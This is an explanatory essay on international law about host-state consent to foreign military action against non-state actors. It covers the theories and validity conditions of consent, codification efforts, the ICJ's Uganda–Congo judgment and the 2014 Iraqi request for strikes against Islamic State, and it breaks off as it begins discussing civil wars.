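# Host-State Consent to Foreign Military Action Against Private Actors

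## What a host state's consent changes in the law on force

Intervention by invitation is the usual legal name for military action by one state on the territory of another, the host state, with the host's consent. The host may request the action or merely permit it. The target is usually a non-state actor, meaning any person or group that is not a state or one of its organs, such as an insurgent army, a terrorist network, a criminal gang or, in principle, even a company. The practice is common. The International Law Association's *Use of Force* (2022), an interim committee report, lists France's deployment in Mali from 2012 to 2022, the US-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq from 2014, the Saudi-led campaign in Yemen and the Russian one in Syria from 2015, and a West African intervention in the Gambia in 2017. In each case, the intervening states relied at least partly on the host's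 consent.

If a country's air force bombs a militia camp in a neighboring country without the host state's consent, international law treats the raid as a use of force against the host state, even if no bomb hits its army. If the host's president had requested the same raid the day before, the host state would not have its main legal complaint. The people in the camp may still have complaints under other rules.

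### The ban on force and its exceptions

A raid without the host state's consent breaks Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which forbids member states to threaten or use force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state", or in any other way that conflicts with the purposes of the UN. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) rejects the argument that a state may bomb a militia under this article because it has no designs on the host's land or independence. The drafting history supports the report. The delegates who drafted the Charter at San Francisco in 1945 included the words about territory and independence to reassure weaker states, and they wanted no loopholes. Even a brief, precise strike on an isolated camp therefore needs a legal justification.

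The UN Charter provides two exceptions to its ban on the use of force. The Security Council, whose decisions on peace and security bind all UN members, may authorize force under Chapter VII. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack, alone or with other states that come to its aid.

Article 2(4) does not mention consent, so the legal basis for relying on it must come from elsewhere. *Intervention by Invitation* (Hafner, 2009) collects the main evidence. In 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression that includes using troops stationed abroad by agreement "in contravention of the conditions provided for in the agreement". That restriction makes little sense unless using them within the conditions is lawful. In 1976 the Security Council, condemning South Africa's aggression against Angola, referred to every state's "inherent and lawful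 right" to request assistance from other states. In 1986 the International Court of Justice remarked in *Nicaragua v. United States* that intervention is "already allowable at the request of the government of a State". The judges added that little would remain of the principle of non-intervention if opposition groups could also make such requests.

The court's remark is weak support for so broad a permission, because it was an aside in a case about American support for rebels and the judges did not explain how far it reached. Hafner thought the only undisputed point was that international law has no unequivocal answer on the rules for such operations. Still, the International Law Association's committee calls it uncontested that consent can provide a legal basis for a cross-border operation, and says the disagreement is over the conditions and limits.

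Lawyers distinguish consent from the Charter's two exceptions, self-defense and Security Council authorization, which permit force that Article 2(4) would otherwise forbid. On the International Law Association's account, force used with valid consent does not breach the article at all, because it is not force against the host state. A state that pleads consent therefore does not have to show, to justify its presence, that there was an armed attack or that its response was necessary and proportionate, as it would if it pleaded self-defense. Its justification depends instead on whether the consent is valid.

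### Two theories of how consent works

The Association's account treats the absence of consent as part of the definition of the force that Article 2(4) forbids. On this view, bombing the militia at the host's request needs no excuse because it falls outside the ban, just as driving off in a neighbor's car with her permission is not theft.

A rival theory treats consent as an excuse. On this view, the ban on force covers an invited raid, but the host's agreement keeps that raid from being wrongful. The theory is based on Article 20 of the articles on state responsibility, which set out when a state answers for breaking international law. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN's expert body for codifying international law, published them in *State responsibility*. Under Article 20, a state's valid consent to an act precludes the act's wrongfulness in relation to that state, as long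 as the act stays within the limits of the consent. The same chapter covers self-defense, necessity and other circumstances that work much like defenses in national law.

The two theories give the same result for the militia raid, but Article 26 of the same text creates a problem. It provides that none of the excuses in the chapter, including consent, applies to the breach of a peremptory norm, which is a rule of international law that states cannot set aside by agreement. The ban on genocide is the standard example, since no government can license another to commit it. Many lawyers hold that the ban on force is also peremptory, as does *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024).

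Together, these premises make the excuse theory hard to defend. If invited force breaches Article 2(4) unless something excuses it, if Article 2(4) is peremptory, and if nothing excuses the breach of a peremptory norm, then the host's consent has no legal effect and an invited raid is as unlawful as an uninvited one. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion, so one of the premises must be rejected.

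The usual view is that invited force does not breach Article 2(4) at all. James Crawford, who led the Commission's articles to completion, suggested in 1999 that some peremptory norms, such as the ban on force, have an "intrinsic" consent element. He thought a state could consent to a particular use of foreign force on its territory but could not abolish the ban in its relations with another state. Butchard (2020), in *Territorial Integrity, Political Independence, and Consent*, finds merit in this but objects that Crawford never showed which part of Article 2(4) contains the consent element, or when consent stops applying the ban and starts displacing it. Butchard argues that the host can waive the protection of its territorial integrity and political independence because these belong to it. It cannot waive the article's closing words, on force inconsistent with the purposes of the UN, because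 they protect something that does not belong to the host. If Butchard is right, some invited force is still illegal under Article 2(4) itself, not only under other rules.

The peremptory norm can also be read more narrowly. The International Law Association left open whether peremptory status attaches to every breach of Article 2(4) or only to aggression, and the International Law Commission's list of clearly accepted peremptory norms includes aggression but not force in general. If only aggression is peremptorily prohibited, consent can work as an ordinary excuse for lesser uses of force. In its commentary on Article 26, the Commission also concedes much of Crawford's point. It wrote that one state cannot release another from a peremptory norm, but that consent may be relevant in applying some of these norms, and that a state may validly agree to a foreign military presence for a lawful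 purpose.

One argument for the excuse theory, despite the trouble it causes, is an objection to the definition theory. In *Military assistance on request and general reasons against force*, Paddeu (2020) objects that the definition theory implies that there is no general reason against force between states, and that consensual force is harmless and needs no justification. She argues that force always harms or threatens peace, no matter who agreed to it. The objection is partly persuasive, since an invited raid kills the same people as an uninvited one. But defenders of the definition theory can accept that the raid does harm and reply that Article 2(4) protects states from one another, while the law of war and human rights law protect the people attacked and require a justification for each bomb.

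Whether consent is an excuse or its absence is part of the ban still makes one practical difference, which is who has to prove what. Under the Commission's commentary, the state that alleges a wrong bears the burden of proof, but a state that relies on an excuse has to prove it. The intervening state would therefore have to prove that it had permission if consent is an excuse, while the host would seem to have to prove that it gave none if the absence of consent is part of the ban. Where the only evidence of an agreement is a conversation between two officials, the burden of proof could decide the case.

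### When consent is valid

Both camps test consent in much the same way. The International Law Association, which holds the definition theory, cites the Commission for its rule on timing, although the Commission's articles are where the excuse theory lives. These are the questions to put to any claim of consent:

1. Did it come from an authority that can bind the state?
2. Did that authority actually give it?
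3. Did it do so freely?
4. Is the consent clear?
5. Did it come before the act?
6. Was it still in force when the act took place?
7. Did the intervening state stay within its terms?

The most troublesome question about consent is who has the authority to give it. The head of state, the head of government and the foreign minister normally do. Former ministers do not, and a general or an intelligence chief needs authority to speak for the state, however useful their cooperation may be. The International Law Commission adds that who can consent may depend on the act. For example, an official who can agree to a search of embassy premises may have no power to grant a military base. If the official lacked authority, it matters whether the intervening state knew or should have known. The Commission also cites the sending of Belgian troops to the Congo in 1960, which raised the question of whether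 a regional authority could give consent or only the central government could.

The law is less settled on how far the host's own constitution matters. Under Graham's manual, mainly the host's domestic law determines who may consent, and the manual notes doubts about whether Grenada's governor-general had the capacity to invite American forces in 1983. The one exception is that a binding Security Council resolution recognizing a government settles the question regardless of domestic law. The Commission, more guardedly, observes that people have sometimes challenged consent because it violated the host's internal law. It leaves the outcome to the international rules on how a state expresses its will and any domestic rules they refer to.

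Sometimes the dispute is over which group is the government. Some lawyers look to effective control, meaning actual power over territory and population, and others to constitutional or electoral title. An armed group that is fighting the government cannot consent for the state, even over land that it holds. Nor can a government that the intervening state has invented. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it claimed an invitation from a "Free Provisional Government of Kuwait", but the Security Council did not accept the claim. The Council often takes a position in such cases. Kritsiotis, Corten and Fox (2023), in *Invitations to Intervene after the Cold War*, report resolutions or presidential statements on 82 percent of consensual interventions since 1990, so the intervening state is not always left to decide for itself whether its invitation was valid.

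Consent must be real, and the Commission does not allow it to be presumed on the ground that the state would have agreed if asked. A state can, however, consent through conduct. In the *Savarkar* arbitration of 1911, the tribunal found that France had implicitly consented to an arrest on its soil because a French gendarme had helped the British authorities make it. Relying on that precedent for an air campaign would be rash. One policeman's conduct may be enough for one arrest, but bombing is a graver matter, and the Commission insists that consent be "clearly established". Neither the Association nor Graham requires a state to announce its consent, so a secret agreement can be valid, but it is hard to prove later, especially if the host has been denying it in public.

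Coercion, fraud, error and corruption can each invalidate consent. The classic case is Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Austria had not consented, and that any consent would have been coerced and would not have excused the annexation. Under Graham's manual, coercion includes threats against officials and any threat or use of force against the state that violates Article 2(4). By that definition, a government that agrees because it needs the intervening state's money or weapons has still agreed freely. The manual's examples of contrived consent are the Soviet Union's claims that Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 had invited its troops.

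The authorities differ slightly on when consent must be given. The Commission accepts consent given in advance or during the act, while the Association requires it before foreign forces enter. Neither accepts consent given afterwards. If the host in our example learns of the raid the next morning and raises no objection, it may lose the right to complain, but the raid was still unlawful when it happened.

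The host state may withdraw its consent at any time and, according to Graham's manual, doesn't have to give reasons. The intervening state then has a reasonable period to leave. If its troops stay longer, they violate international law. If they keep fighting or resist the host by force, the Association thinks they may be using force unlawfully.

Even while consent lasts, it covers only what the host agreed to. In the Commission's examples, permission for commercial flights does not cover aircraft carrying troops, and permission to station soldiers for a fixed period does not cover staying after that period ends. Breaking a side condition is less serious. For example, failing to pay rent is wrongful, but it does not turn a visiting force into an army of occupation. The host can waive only its own rights, so it cannot authorize an attack on a third country's embassy or on a third country's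 troops who are lawfully on its soil.

### Attempts to write the rules down

The Institut de droit international, a private academy of international lawyers founded in 1873, has taken up the subject twice. In 1975 it called on states to assist neither side in a civil war. Hafner records the vote as 16 in favor, 6 against and 16 abstaining. The Institut returned to the question at Rhodes in 2011, with Hafner as rapporteur, but its members were so divided over civil wars that they left them out of the new resolution.

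The Institut de droit international's 2011 resolution *Military assistance on request* applies when one state sends armed forces to another, at the other's request, to deal with riots, isolated and sporadic violence, or terrorism. The violence must stay below the level of a non-international armed conflict, which is fighting between a state and an organized armed group intense enough for the law of war to apply. Most foreign campaigns against insurgents therefore fall outside the resolution, which suits action against private actors who are violent or defiant but do not amount to an army.

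The resolution requires a request that is valid, specific and consistent with the host's international obligations. Even under a standing treaty, the host must make a fresh request for the case at hand, and it may withdraw its consent at any time, whatever the treaty provides. The intervening state must keep to the agreed terms and period, and may not send forces contrary to a Chapter VII resolution on the situation. States also may not give assistance whose object is to support an established government "against its own population". This prohibition is hard to apply because rioters are part of the population, and helping governments with riots is one of the resolution's purposes.

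The boldest part is the rule that the UN Secretary-General must be notified of any request that leads to military assistance. The text does not specify which of the two states must send the notice, and it sets no consequence for failing to do so. Since Graham's manual finds no publicity requirement in state practice, the rule is better read as a proposal than as a description of existing law. It would be inconvenient for a government that wants foreign strikes but does not want its voters to know about them.

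The International Law Association set its own committee to work on the subject in November 2018 and gave it a wider brief. The committee covers any act that would violate the ban on force without consent: drone strikes on suspected terrorists, pursuit of criminals across a border, the supply of arms and training, and troops who stay longer than the host state allows, even if they never fire a shot. It does not cover funding alone. Its work includes consent given by treaty and civil wars, which the Institut had avoided. The committee also regards it as "wholly immaterial" which state first proposed the intervention. An intervening state may ask for permission, provided that it gets valid permission before it acts.

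The pandemic delayed this work, and the Association extended the mandate to 2026. The outline in the interim report lists questions still to be decided, including whether consent is part of the ban on force or a defense to its breach, whether tacit or covert consent suffices, and whether consent can ever apply retroactively. The Association scheduled committee reports and resolutions for its *82nd Biennial International Law Conference Vienna 2026*, from 17 to 21 August, and plans to publish the full conference report in 2027. It remains unconfirmed whether the committee's final report was among those scheduled. Until the final report is available, readers have to rely on the interim report, though the committee's officers called their draft subject to change.

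### Being there, and attacking

Intervening states often plead self-defense even when they have consent. Consent can lapse, the host may deny it, other states may dispute the authority of the government that gave it, and it does not extend across borders that militias cross freely. Self-defense avoids these problems but raises another serious one, because the host state may not have attacked anybody. In a 2004 advisory opinion the International Court of Justice seemed to confine the right to attacks by states. But Article 51 does not specify who the attacker must be, and many states have since invoked it against armed groups abroad, notably against Islamic State in Syria. They often add that the host is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group itself. This claim remains disputed, and it may expose weak states most, since they are the least able to police their own territory. The International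 Law Association accepts it only as part of the test of necessity. There must still be an armed attack, the host should if possible have the chance to deal with the group first, and the response must be proportionate. A host that has asked for help is plainly willing, so an intervening state that also has consent must argue that the host is unable.

All of this concerns whether the foreign force may be there at all. Consent does very little to determine which rules govern each attack. According to Graham's manual, the host's consent cannot make lawful what would be unlawful if the host did it itself. For example, if a president could not lawfully order her own air force to bomb a village, she cannot make the bombing lawful by asking another state to do it. Consent also does not release the intervening state from its own obligations, including human rights duties that apply to its forces abroad.

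Foreign pilots invited to bomb a militia's camp need a second legal basis besides the host state's consent. If the militia is organized and the fighting is intense enough to count as an armed conflict, the law of war applies, and the pilots may target the militia's fighters, subject to the rules that protect civilians. Otherwise, law-enforcement rules apply, which permit intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Bombing men asleep in their tents will almost never meet that standard, even with the host state's consent.

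## Uganda in Congo: limits and withdrawal of consent

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) gave the leading ruling on consent to operations against armed groups in *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005). Ugandan troops had entered the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997, with its government's permission, to fight Ugandan rebels. A year later they were capturing Congolese towns. The court held that this campaign was a grave violation of Article 2(4). The vote on the use of force was 16 to 1, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005).

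To justify its six years in Congo, Uganda pleaded consent for the period up to September 11, 1998, and self-defense for the period from then until July 10, 1999. It pleaded consent again, this time under a ceasefire agreement, for the period until its last troops left in June 2003.

### From guest to invader

Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrew President Mobutu of Zaire in May 1997 with help from Uganda and Rwanda, and became president of the country, renamed the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He and Uganda both opposed the rebels along their shared border, chiefly the Allied Democratic Forces (ADF), a Ugandan group that raided Uganda from the Congolese side of the Ruwenzori Mountains. The central government had almost no presence in that area, which is more than 1,500 kilometers from the capital, Kinshasa. According to Uganda, Kabila invited it to send troops because his own army could not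 control the region. Uganda sent two battalions in December 1997 and a third in April 1998, about 2,000 soldiers in all.

On April 27, 1998, the two governments signed a protocol agreeing that their armies would "co-operate in order to insure security and peace along the common border". As late as early July, Congo authorized Ugandan units to move to Ntabi to fight the ADF more effectively.

By then Kabila was trying to loosen his foreign backers' hold on the country. Rwandan officers held many senior posts in his army, including chief of staff. On July 28 he published a statement ending the Rwandan military presence and thanking the Rwandan people for their solidarity. The statement did not mention Uganda, but its last sentence announced "the end of the presence of all foreign military forces in the Congo".

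On August 2 a Congolese brigade in the east mutinied, and that night, by Congo's account, soldiers tried to overthrow Kabila. Ugandan troops took the border town of Beni on August 7. At a summit in Victoria Falls on August 7 and 8, Congo accused Rwanda and Uganda of invading it. The Ugandans took Bunia on August 13 and Watsa later that month. By September 1 they were at the airport in Kisangani, deep in the interior, and by July 1999 they had reached Gbadolite in the north.

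Congo also alleged that Ugandans joined an airborne assault on August 4 at Kitona, some 1,800 kilometers from the Ugandan border. The judges found the allegation unproven. Congo's evidence included a captured tank, but Congo's own army used tanks of the same type.

### Where the consent came from

Both governments misread the April protocol. Congo argued that it promised cooperation but did not invite Uganda to send its army. Uganda treated it as a treaty that authorized its presence until Congo formally denounced it.

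The ICJ concluded that the protocol continued an existing permission but was not its source. Ugandan troops had operated in eastern Congo for months before the protocol without objection from Congo, and they continued in the same way afterwards. Since the original permission was informal, the court held that Congo could withdraw it at any time "without further formalities being necessary".

This is the passage to cite for the idea that a host can consent by tolerating foreign troops, but it should be cited with some care. Congo had acknowledged that the Ugandans were there with its government's consent, so the judges did not have to infer consent from silence alone. An intervening state whose host admits nothing would have a harder time proving consent, because the International Law Commission insists that it be clearly established. Inferring consent from practice also has a drawback for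 the intervening state, because the practice limits what the host has agreed to. Congo had tolerated operations against rebels near the border, so it had consented only to those.

### How the consent ended

Uganda said that Kabila's statement of July 28 applied only to Rwandans. Congo replied that the word "all" in the statement included Ugandans. It said Kabila had not named them because there were very few of them and because he did not suspect them, as he did the Rwandans, of plotting against him.

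The judges found Kabila's July statement ambiguous and did not try to settle what it meant. They relied instead on Congo's later accusation, made at a summit, that Uganda had invaded. Because this accusation was incompatible with consent to Ugandan troops, they concluded that Congo's consent had ended by August 8 "at the latest".

The legal status of Uganda's troops during those eleven days remains unsettled. The judges found no breach before August 7, so Uganda was not held responsible for failing to leave on an unclear order. But they didn't rule that soldiers who stayed in place that week were there lawfully, and Congo had dated its own claims only from August 2. The ruling is therefore weak support for a grace period.

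The ruling on formalities also leaves open whether a host that first admitted foreign troops under a treaty with a notice period can withdraw consent without observing that period. The judges could set aside the question of denouncing the protocol because the protocol was not the source of Congo's consent. The Institut de droit international's 2011 resolution would let the host disregard the notice period, but the Congo judgment is not authority for that.

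### Limits of place and purpose

The judges gave more weight to the limits of Congo's consent than to the date Congo withdrew it. Congo had accepted Ugandan action against rebels on its eastern border, in particular to stop them crossing it. Even if the consent had lasted well beyond July 1998, it would have remained restricted in "geographic location and objectives".

Uganda's first breach took place close to the border, around Beni, where by its own account its battalions were already present with permission at the start of August. A geographic limit alone would not have prohibited what they did there on August 7. The judges relied on the purpose of the operations, because the Ugandans were no longer fighting rebels who raided across the border but assaulting towns and seizing airfields. The judges found this so far outside the understanding between the two governments that the date on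 which consent ended was "irrelevant". The judgment accordingly dates the unlawful force from August 7, a day before the latest date on which the consent could have expired.

The best evidence of the change came from Uganda's own military. General Kazini, who commanded the Ugandan forces in Congo, testified before the Porter Commission, a Ugandan judicial inquiry into the plunder of Congo's resources. He described operations before August 7 as normal counterinsurgency. After the mutiny, he said, Uganda decided to launch an offensive together with the Congolese rebels "to crush the bandits together with their FAC allies". The FAC was the Congolese army, so Uganda was claiming that the Congolese government had consented to an offensive against its own soldiers.

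The geographic limit on Congo's consent matters more for the later advance. Another Ugandan officer testified that his brigade had fought the ADF on its way to Isiro, where he was then based. Congo had agreed to Uganda fighting the ADF, but Isiro is some 580 kilometers from the border. An intervening state that follows its original enemy beyond the agreed area needs new consent.

### Why the ceasefire did not restore consent

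In July 1999 Congo, Uganda and four other states signed a ceasefire agreement at Lusaka. It required foreign forces to remain in their recorded positions until they withdrew, which was to happen 180 days after signature, subject to a series of milestones. Uganda argued that by signing, Congo had consented to Ugandan forces' presence for at least those 180 days, and for longer if the milestones were delayed, as they were.

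The ICJ rejected Uganda's argument that Congo had consented to the presence of Ugandan troops by signing the Lusaka Agreement. The agreement started from "the realities on the ground", including a large Ugandan army, and set out an orderly process for the army's withdrawal. Congo agreed to that process without accepting that the army had any right to be there. Two later plans, signed at Kampala and Harare, changed the timetable but not the legal position.

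Judge Parra-Aranguren, who otherwise voted with the majority on the use of force, thought this left Uganda with no lawful option, because its troops would be in Congo unlawfully if they kept to the timetable and would break the agreement if they left on any other schedule. According to the ICJ's summary of his opinion, he considered that Congo had consented while these agreements were in force, but not retroactively.

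His objection is a good one, and the majority does not fully answer it, but the majority's rule protects host states better. If signing a withdrawal timetable made an invading army's presence lawful, even only from that day on, an invaded government would have to give up part of its legal case to get a ceasefire, and some governments would refuse. An intervening state that wants its troops' presence to be lawful while it withdraws can ask for explicit consent, as Uganda eventually did. Under the Luanda agreement of September 2002, Ugandan troops were to stay on the slopes of Mount Ruwenzori until the two countries had set up security arrangements on the border. The judges accepted that clause as consent, but only for that area.

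### The plea of self-defense

Once Uganda could no longer rely on consent, it needed to show self-defense, but it had prepared that argument poorly. It had defended its August operations before the court solely on the basis of consent, so it had no other justification for capturing the border towns. For the period from September, it relied on a resolution of its military high command dated September 11, 1998. The resolution was the basis for an operation called "Safe Haven", whose stated purpose was "to secure Uganda's legitimate security interests". Only one of the five interests listed concerned a response to past events, and the rest were preventive, such as denying Sudan the use of Congolese territory.

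On June 8, 1998, ADF fighters killed 33 students at a technical school in Kichwamba, Uganda, and abducted 106. But the ICJ found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved in the ADF's attacks. Much of Uganda's evidence was its own internal documents, many of them unsigned. Uganda also had not reported to the Security Council in August or early September that it was acting in self-defense, as Article 51 requires. The court concluded that Uganda had no right of self-defense against Congo. It added that taking airports and towns "many hundreds of kilometres" from the border would not seem proportionate to cross-border raids.

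The judges then declined to decide whether, and on what conditions, a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces acting without state support. This is awkward because, if such a right exists, the lack of proof against Congo's government cannot by itself defeat Uganda's claim. The two parts of the ruling are consistent only if the judges rejected a war against Congo but left open a narrower action against the ADF itself.

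Judges Kooijmans and Simma both criticized the Court for not deciding whether a state may act in self-defense against irregulars when no state is responsible for their attacks. They thought it may, if the attacks are grave enough. Kooijmans nonetheless found that Uganda's actions from September 1 onwards were neither necessary nor proportionate, so self-defense would not have justified the campaign even under this broader rule. It is therefore uncertain whether an intervening state that loses its host's consent may still strike the armed group, but it may not seize the host's towns.

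### What it cost

In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay Congo $325 million in compensation, ruling in February 2022 on a case Congo had filed in June 1999. The award comprised $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for damaged property and $60 million for lost natural resources, the Panafrican News Agency reported. Uganda was to pay in five yearly instalments of $65 million, the last due on September 1, 2026, according to Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*.

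Congo had asked for $11 billion, according to DW's *ICJ orders Uganda to pay $325 million in reparations to DRC* (2022), and received about 3 percent of that. One reason was insufficient evidence. The Citizen's *UN court orders Uganda to pay DR Congo $325m as war damages* (2022) reported that Congo had failed to show that Uganda was directly responsible for more than 15,000 of the hundreds of thousands of deaths in the war.

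The $325 million covers some acts that no invitation would have made lawful. UN Geneva's *UN's top court orders Uganda to pay $325 million to DR Congo* (2022) lists killings, rape and the recruitment of child soldiers under damage to persons. But exceeding consent also widened Uganda's liability. In the district of Ituri, the Ugandan army replaced the Congolese government's authority with its own, and General Kazini created a new province and appointed its governor. The 2005 judgment held that this made Uganda an occupying power, with a duty to protect the inhabitants from other armed groups as well as from its own soldiers. Judge Verhoeven went further in a declaration, arguing that a state that invades unlawfully must pay for all the resulting harm, even harm from acts that comply with the law of war.

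### When the host's signals are mixed

The judges' reasoning implies a cautious course for a government that receives a message like Kabila's, though they did not set one out. The intervening state should ask the host's president or foreign minister in writing whether the permission still stands. Until it has an answer, it should send no more troops and keep those already there to the places and tasks the host has accepted. Ten days after Kabila's ambiguous statement, Uganda was instead attacking Beni, and its minister of state for defense later told the Porter Commission that troops had gone in "when there was confusion inside the DRC". Confusion in the host state does not widen its consent, even if it makes the intervening state's border more dangerous.

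A host state that publicly accuses the intervening state of invasion withdraws its consent, though this may not hold if the host privately says the opposite, as Pakistan's government later did. Once consent is withdrawn, the troops must stop operations and leave. Graham's manual allows them a reasonable period to do so, but Uganda never tested this rule because its army was advancing. If leaving at once would be dangerous, the intervening state should get the host's express permission to stay temporarily. The permission should name the area and the event that will end it, as the Luanda agreement did for Mount Ruwenzori.

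If foreign troops keep fighting after the host state withdraws consent, they lose their legal cover and the host may use force to expel them. The ICJ held that Congo had this right against Ugandan troops after August 7, and that a state defending itself may invite others to help. Angola and Zimbabwe came to Kabila's aid. Uganda complained that he had also invited Sudan, its long-time enemy. The judges found the evidence for Sudan's role unreliable, but held that Congo would have been entitled to Sudanese help against the rebels, and that inviting Sudan would not in itself have given Uganda a right to use force.

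## Iraq 2014: an open request for help against Islamic State

Unlike Congo, Iraq put its request for help in writing in 2014, and the UN circulated it. Islamic State, the jihadist group called ISIL or ISIS in documents of the time, had captured the city of Mosul in June and was pushing south. Bannelier-Christakis records in *Military Interventions against ISIL in Iraq, Syria and Libya* (2016) that a US-led coalition had carried out 6,763 air strikes against the group in Iraq by February 2016. By then, no state had objected to their legality.

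### What Iraq asked for

In Iraq's first letter, *Letter dated 25 June 2014 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, its UN ambassador, Alhakim (2014), forwarded an appeal from the foreign minister, Hoshyar Zebari, for military training, advanced technology and weapons. Zebari did not ask for airstrikes. He spent most of the letter explaining why Iraq deserved this support. Iraqis had just elected a new parliament, with UN help in announcing the results. Islamic State was on the international list of terrorist organizations and was bringing in fighters from Syria. Zebari counted more than 300 suicide bombings in the past year.

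Zebari required that any help respect Iraq's sovereignty and constitution and follow agreements that the Iraqi government had approved through its constitutional institutions. A host can use such conditions to settle how far its constitution limits its consent. A state that helps Iraq on those terms cannot easily say later that Iraqi law did not concern it.

By September Iraq had a new government, and the new foreign minister, Ibrahim al-Jaafari, asked for more help. Alhakim (2014), in *Letter dated 20 September 2014 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, passed on his statement that Iraq had asked the United States to lead an international campaign of strikes on Islamic State's bases, "with our express consent". The strikes were meant to end the threat to Iraq, protect its citizens and help its forces regain control of the borders. Al-Jaafari wanted further help "for the specific purpose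 of targeting ISIL". He named no other enemy, and the only foreign combat role he described was in the air.

The phrase "with our express consent" in the September letter could mean that Iraq was consenting in the letter itself, or that each strike would need its approval. The British government read it the first way. The second reading has some support, since al-Jaafari also insisted on Iraq's ability to make its own decisions and spoke of air cover "in coordination with the Iraqi armed forces". An intervening state that kept the Iraqi command informed of its strikes would have been legally safe on either reading.

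The other phrase concerns civilians. The letter welcomes a promise of air cover that 26 states had made in Paris on September 15, on the understanding that "populated areas are not struck". The phrase describes what the Paris conference had promised and does not appear in the sentence about consent. If it was still a condition of Iraq's consent, any bomb on a building in Mosul exceeded that consent. Iraq later fought to retake Mosul with coalition aircraft overhead, which suggests that it did not regard the phrase as a ban. A host state that wants such a limit to be binding should include it in the sentence that gives consent.

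### The strikes came before the letter

American aircraft began bombing on August 8, six weeks before Iraq requested strikes in writing. Consent cannot be retroactive, so the legality of the August strikes depends on what Iraq had said by then.

The American record of Iraq's request is good, though the wording changed. In his August 7 statement, printed in the Times Free Press, President Obama said that the United States had a mandate to help, namely "a request from the Iraqi government". The next day, Obama (2014), in *Letter from the President*, told Congress only that he was acting "in coordination with the Iraqi government". By September 1, the White House's *Letter from the President* (2014) said "in coordination with and at the request of" that government. Unless Obama was wrong, his August 7 statement rules out a late request, which the letters to Congress alone might suggest. Al-Jaafari's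 letter supports him by thanking the United States for help already given "in response to Iraq's specific requests", so it is evidence of earlier consent and does not need to apply retroactively.

The purpose of the strikes also grew. In August Obama told Congress that they would be limited to protecting American personnel by stopping the advance on the city of Erbil, and to helping Iraqi forces break the siege of Mount Sinjar, where civilians were trapped. On August 30 he added the town of Amirli. By September 23 he was reporting a sustained campaign to "degrade, and ultimately defeat" Islamic State, according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security. The center's database of such reports classes the international legal basis for this one as the consent of the territorial state. Permission to relieve a siege would not have covered the wider campaign, but Iraq's letter, dated three days before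 the September 23 report, did.

### Why nobody disputed the consent

The states that joined could cite a public written request from Iraq, which few governments that rely on consent can do. The UK government's *Summary of the government legal position on military action in Iraq* (2014) quotes al-Jaafari's request and calls it "a clear and unequivocal legal basis". It also says that the prohibition on force "does not apply" where the territorial state requests or consents to it, so Britain sides with those who treat the absence of consent as part of the prohibition. The House of Commons approved air strikes the next day by 524 votes to 43. When a member of the public later made a freedom of information request for evidence that Iraq had authorized British action, the government replied that al-Jaafari's letter was on the UN's website.

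The motion before the Commons also mentioned a specific request to Britain (Hansard, 2014). This helped Britain's case because al-Jaafari, in his letter, asked the United States to lead an international effort but did not list who else could take part. France also received its own request from Baghdad, and its foreign minister told the Security Council on September 19 that French air support had begun that morning in response. Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Jordan and the Netherlands also carried out strikes in Iraq.

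Iraq also consented to help from America's rivals. It signed a military pact with Iran in December 2014, and in October 2015 it authorized Russia to hit Islamic State convoys coming from Syria. Washington opposed a Russian campaign in Iraq and reportedly told Iraqi leaders to choose between American and Russian help. But Bannelier-Christakis notes that Washington did not argue that Russia would break the law by acting on Iraq's authorization.

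The reaction to Turkey's deployment of troops without Iraq's consent is the clearest sign that consent mattered. In December 2015 Turkey sent what Iraq described as hundreds of soldiers, with tanks, to an area near Mosul, about 110 kilometers inside Iraq. Turkey said it was protecting its trainers, who were working with forces opposed to Islamic State. Iraq called the deployment an act of aggression. The Arab League demanded an immediate withdrawal, and the United States called on Turkey to remove any forces that Baghdad had not authorized. Turkey replied that there had been a "miscommunication" about a routine rotation in a training program that Iraq had requested. It did not claim that fighting terrorists entitled it to be there uninvited. The coalition was bombing the same enemy, so it is hard to explain the different reaction except by Turkey's lack of permission.

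Iraq's government could still speak for the country even though it had lost much of its territory. According to a UN Security Council record, Islamic State had taken about $450 million from the central bank's coffers in Mosul and controlled oil fields and pipelines. But the government remained in Baghdad, other states dealt with it as Iraq, and no state recognized Islamic State. Loss of territory seriously challenges a government's authority when the government has fled its capital, as Yemen's president later did.

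The Security Council removed most of the remaining doubt about which side was Iraq's government. On September 19, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Expresses Deep Outrage at 'ISIL'* (2014), it welcomed the new government and urged states to expand their support for it against Islamic State, in accordance with international law. The Council did not authorize the use of force, so the legal basis still had to come from Iraq.

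Olivier Corten, a Belgian international lawyer, points out in his chapter *Intervention by Invitation* (2023) that Iraq's political order resulted from the American-led invasion of 2003, which most UN members considered illegal. States might have refused to recognize the government on the principle that unlawful acts do not create rights. They did not do so, and the Security Council had endorsed an interim Iraqi government in June 2004. Corten also notes that Islamic State grew out of armed opposition to a government that many Sunni Arabs accused of oppressing them. Other states could have described the fighting as a civil war, but they labeled the group terrorist from the outset and ignored the grievance.

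A post on Cambridge University Press's blog makes the related complaint that, in the British debate, Iraq's consent served as a "shortcut" past wider questions of legality and of popular support within Iraq. The complaint is fair as criticism of the debate but weaker as a legal argument, because international law lets a government consent on its state's behalf without first showing that its people agree, unless the rules on civil war require otherwise.

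### May a government invite help in a civil war?

Some lawyers argue that when a government and rebels are fighting over who should rule, neither side may bring in foreign troops. This view, often called negative equality, is based on self-determination, the right of a people to choose its own government without outside interference. They reason that a foreign air force that joins the government's side helps decide who rules, so the people no longer decide for themselves. The government's invitation does not solve this problem, in their view, because whether it should be the government is what is in dispute.

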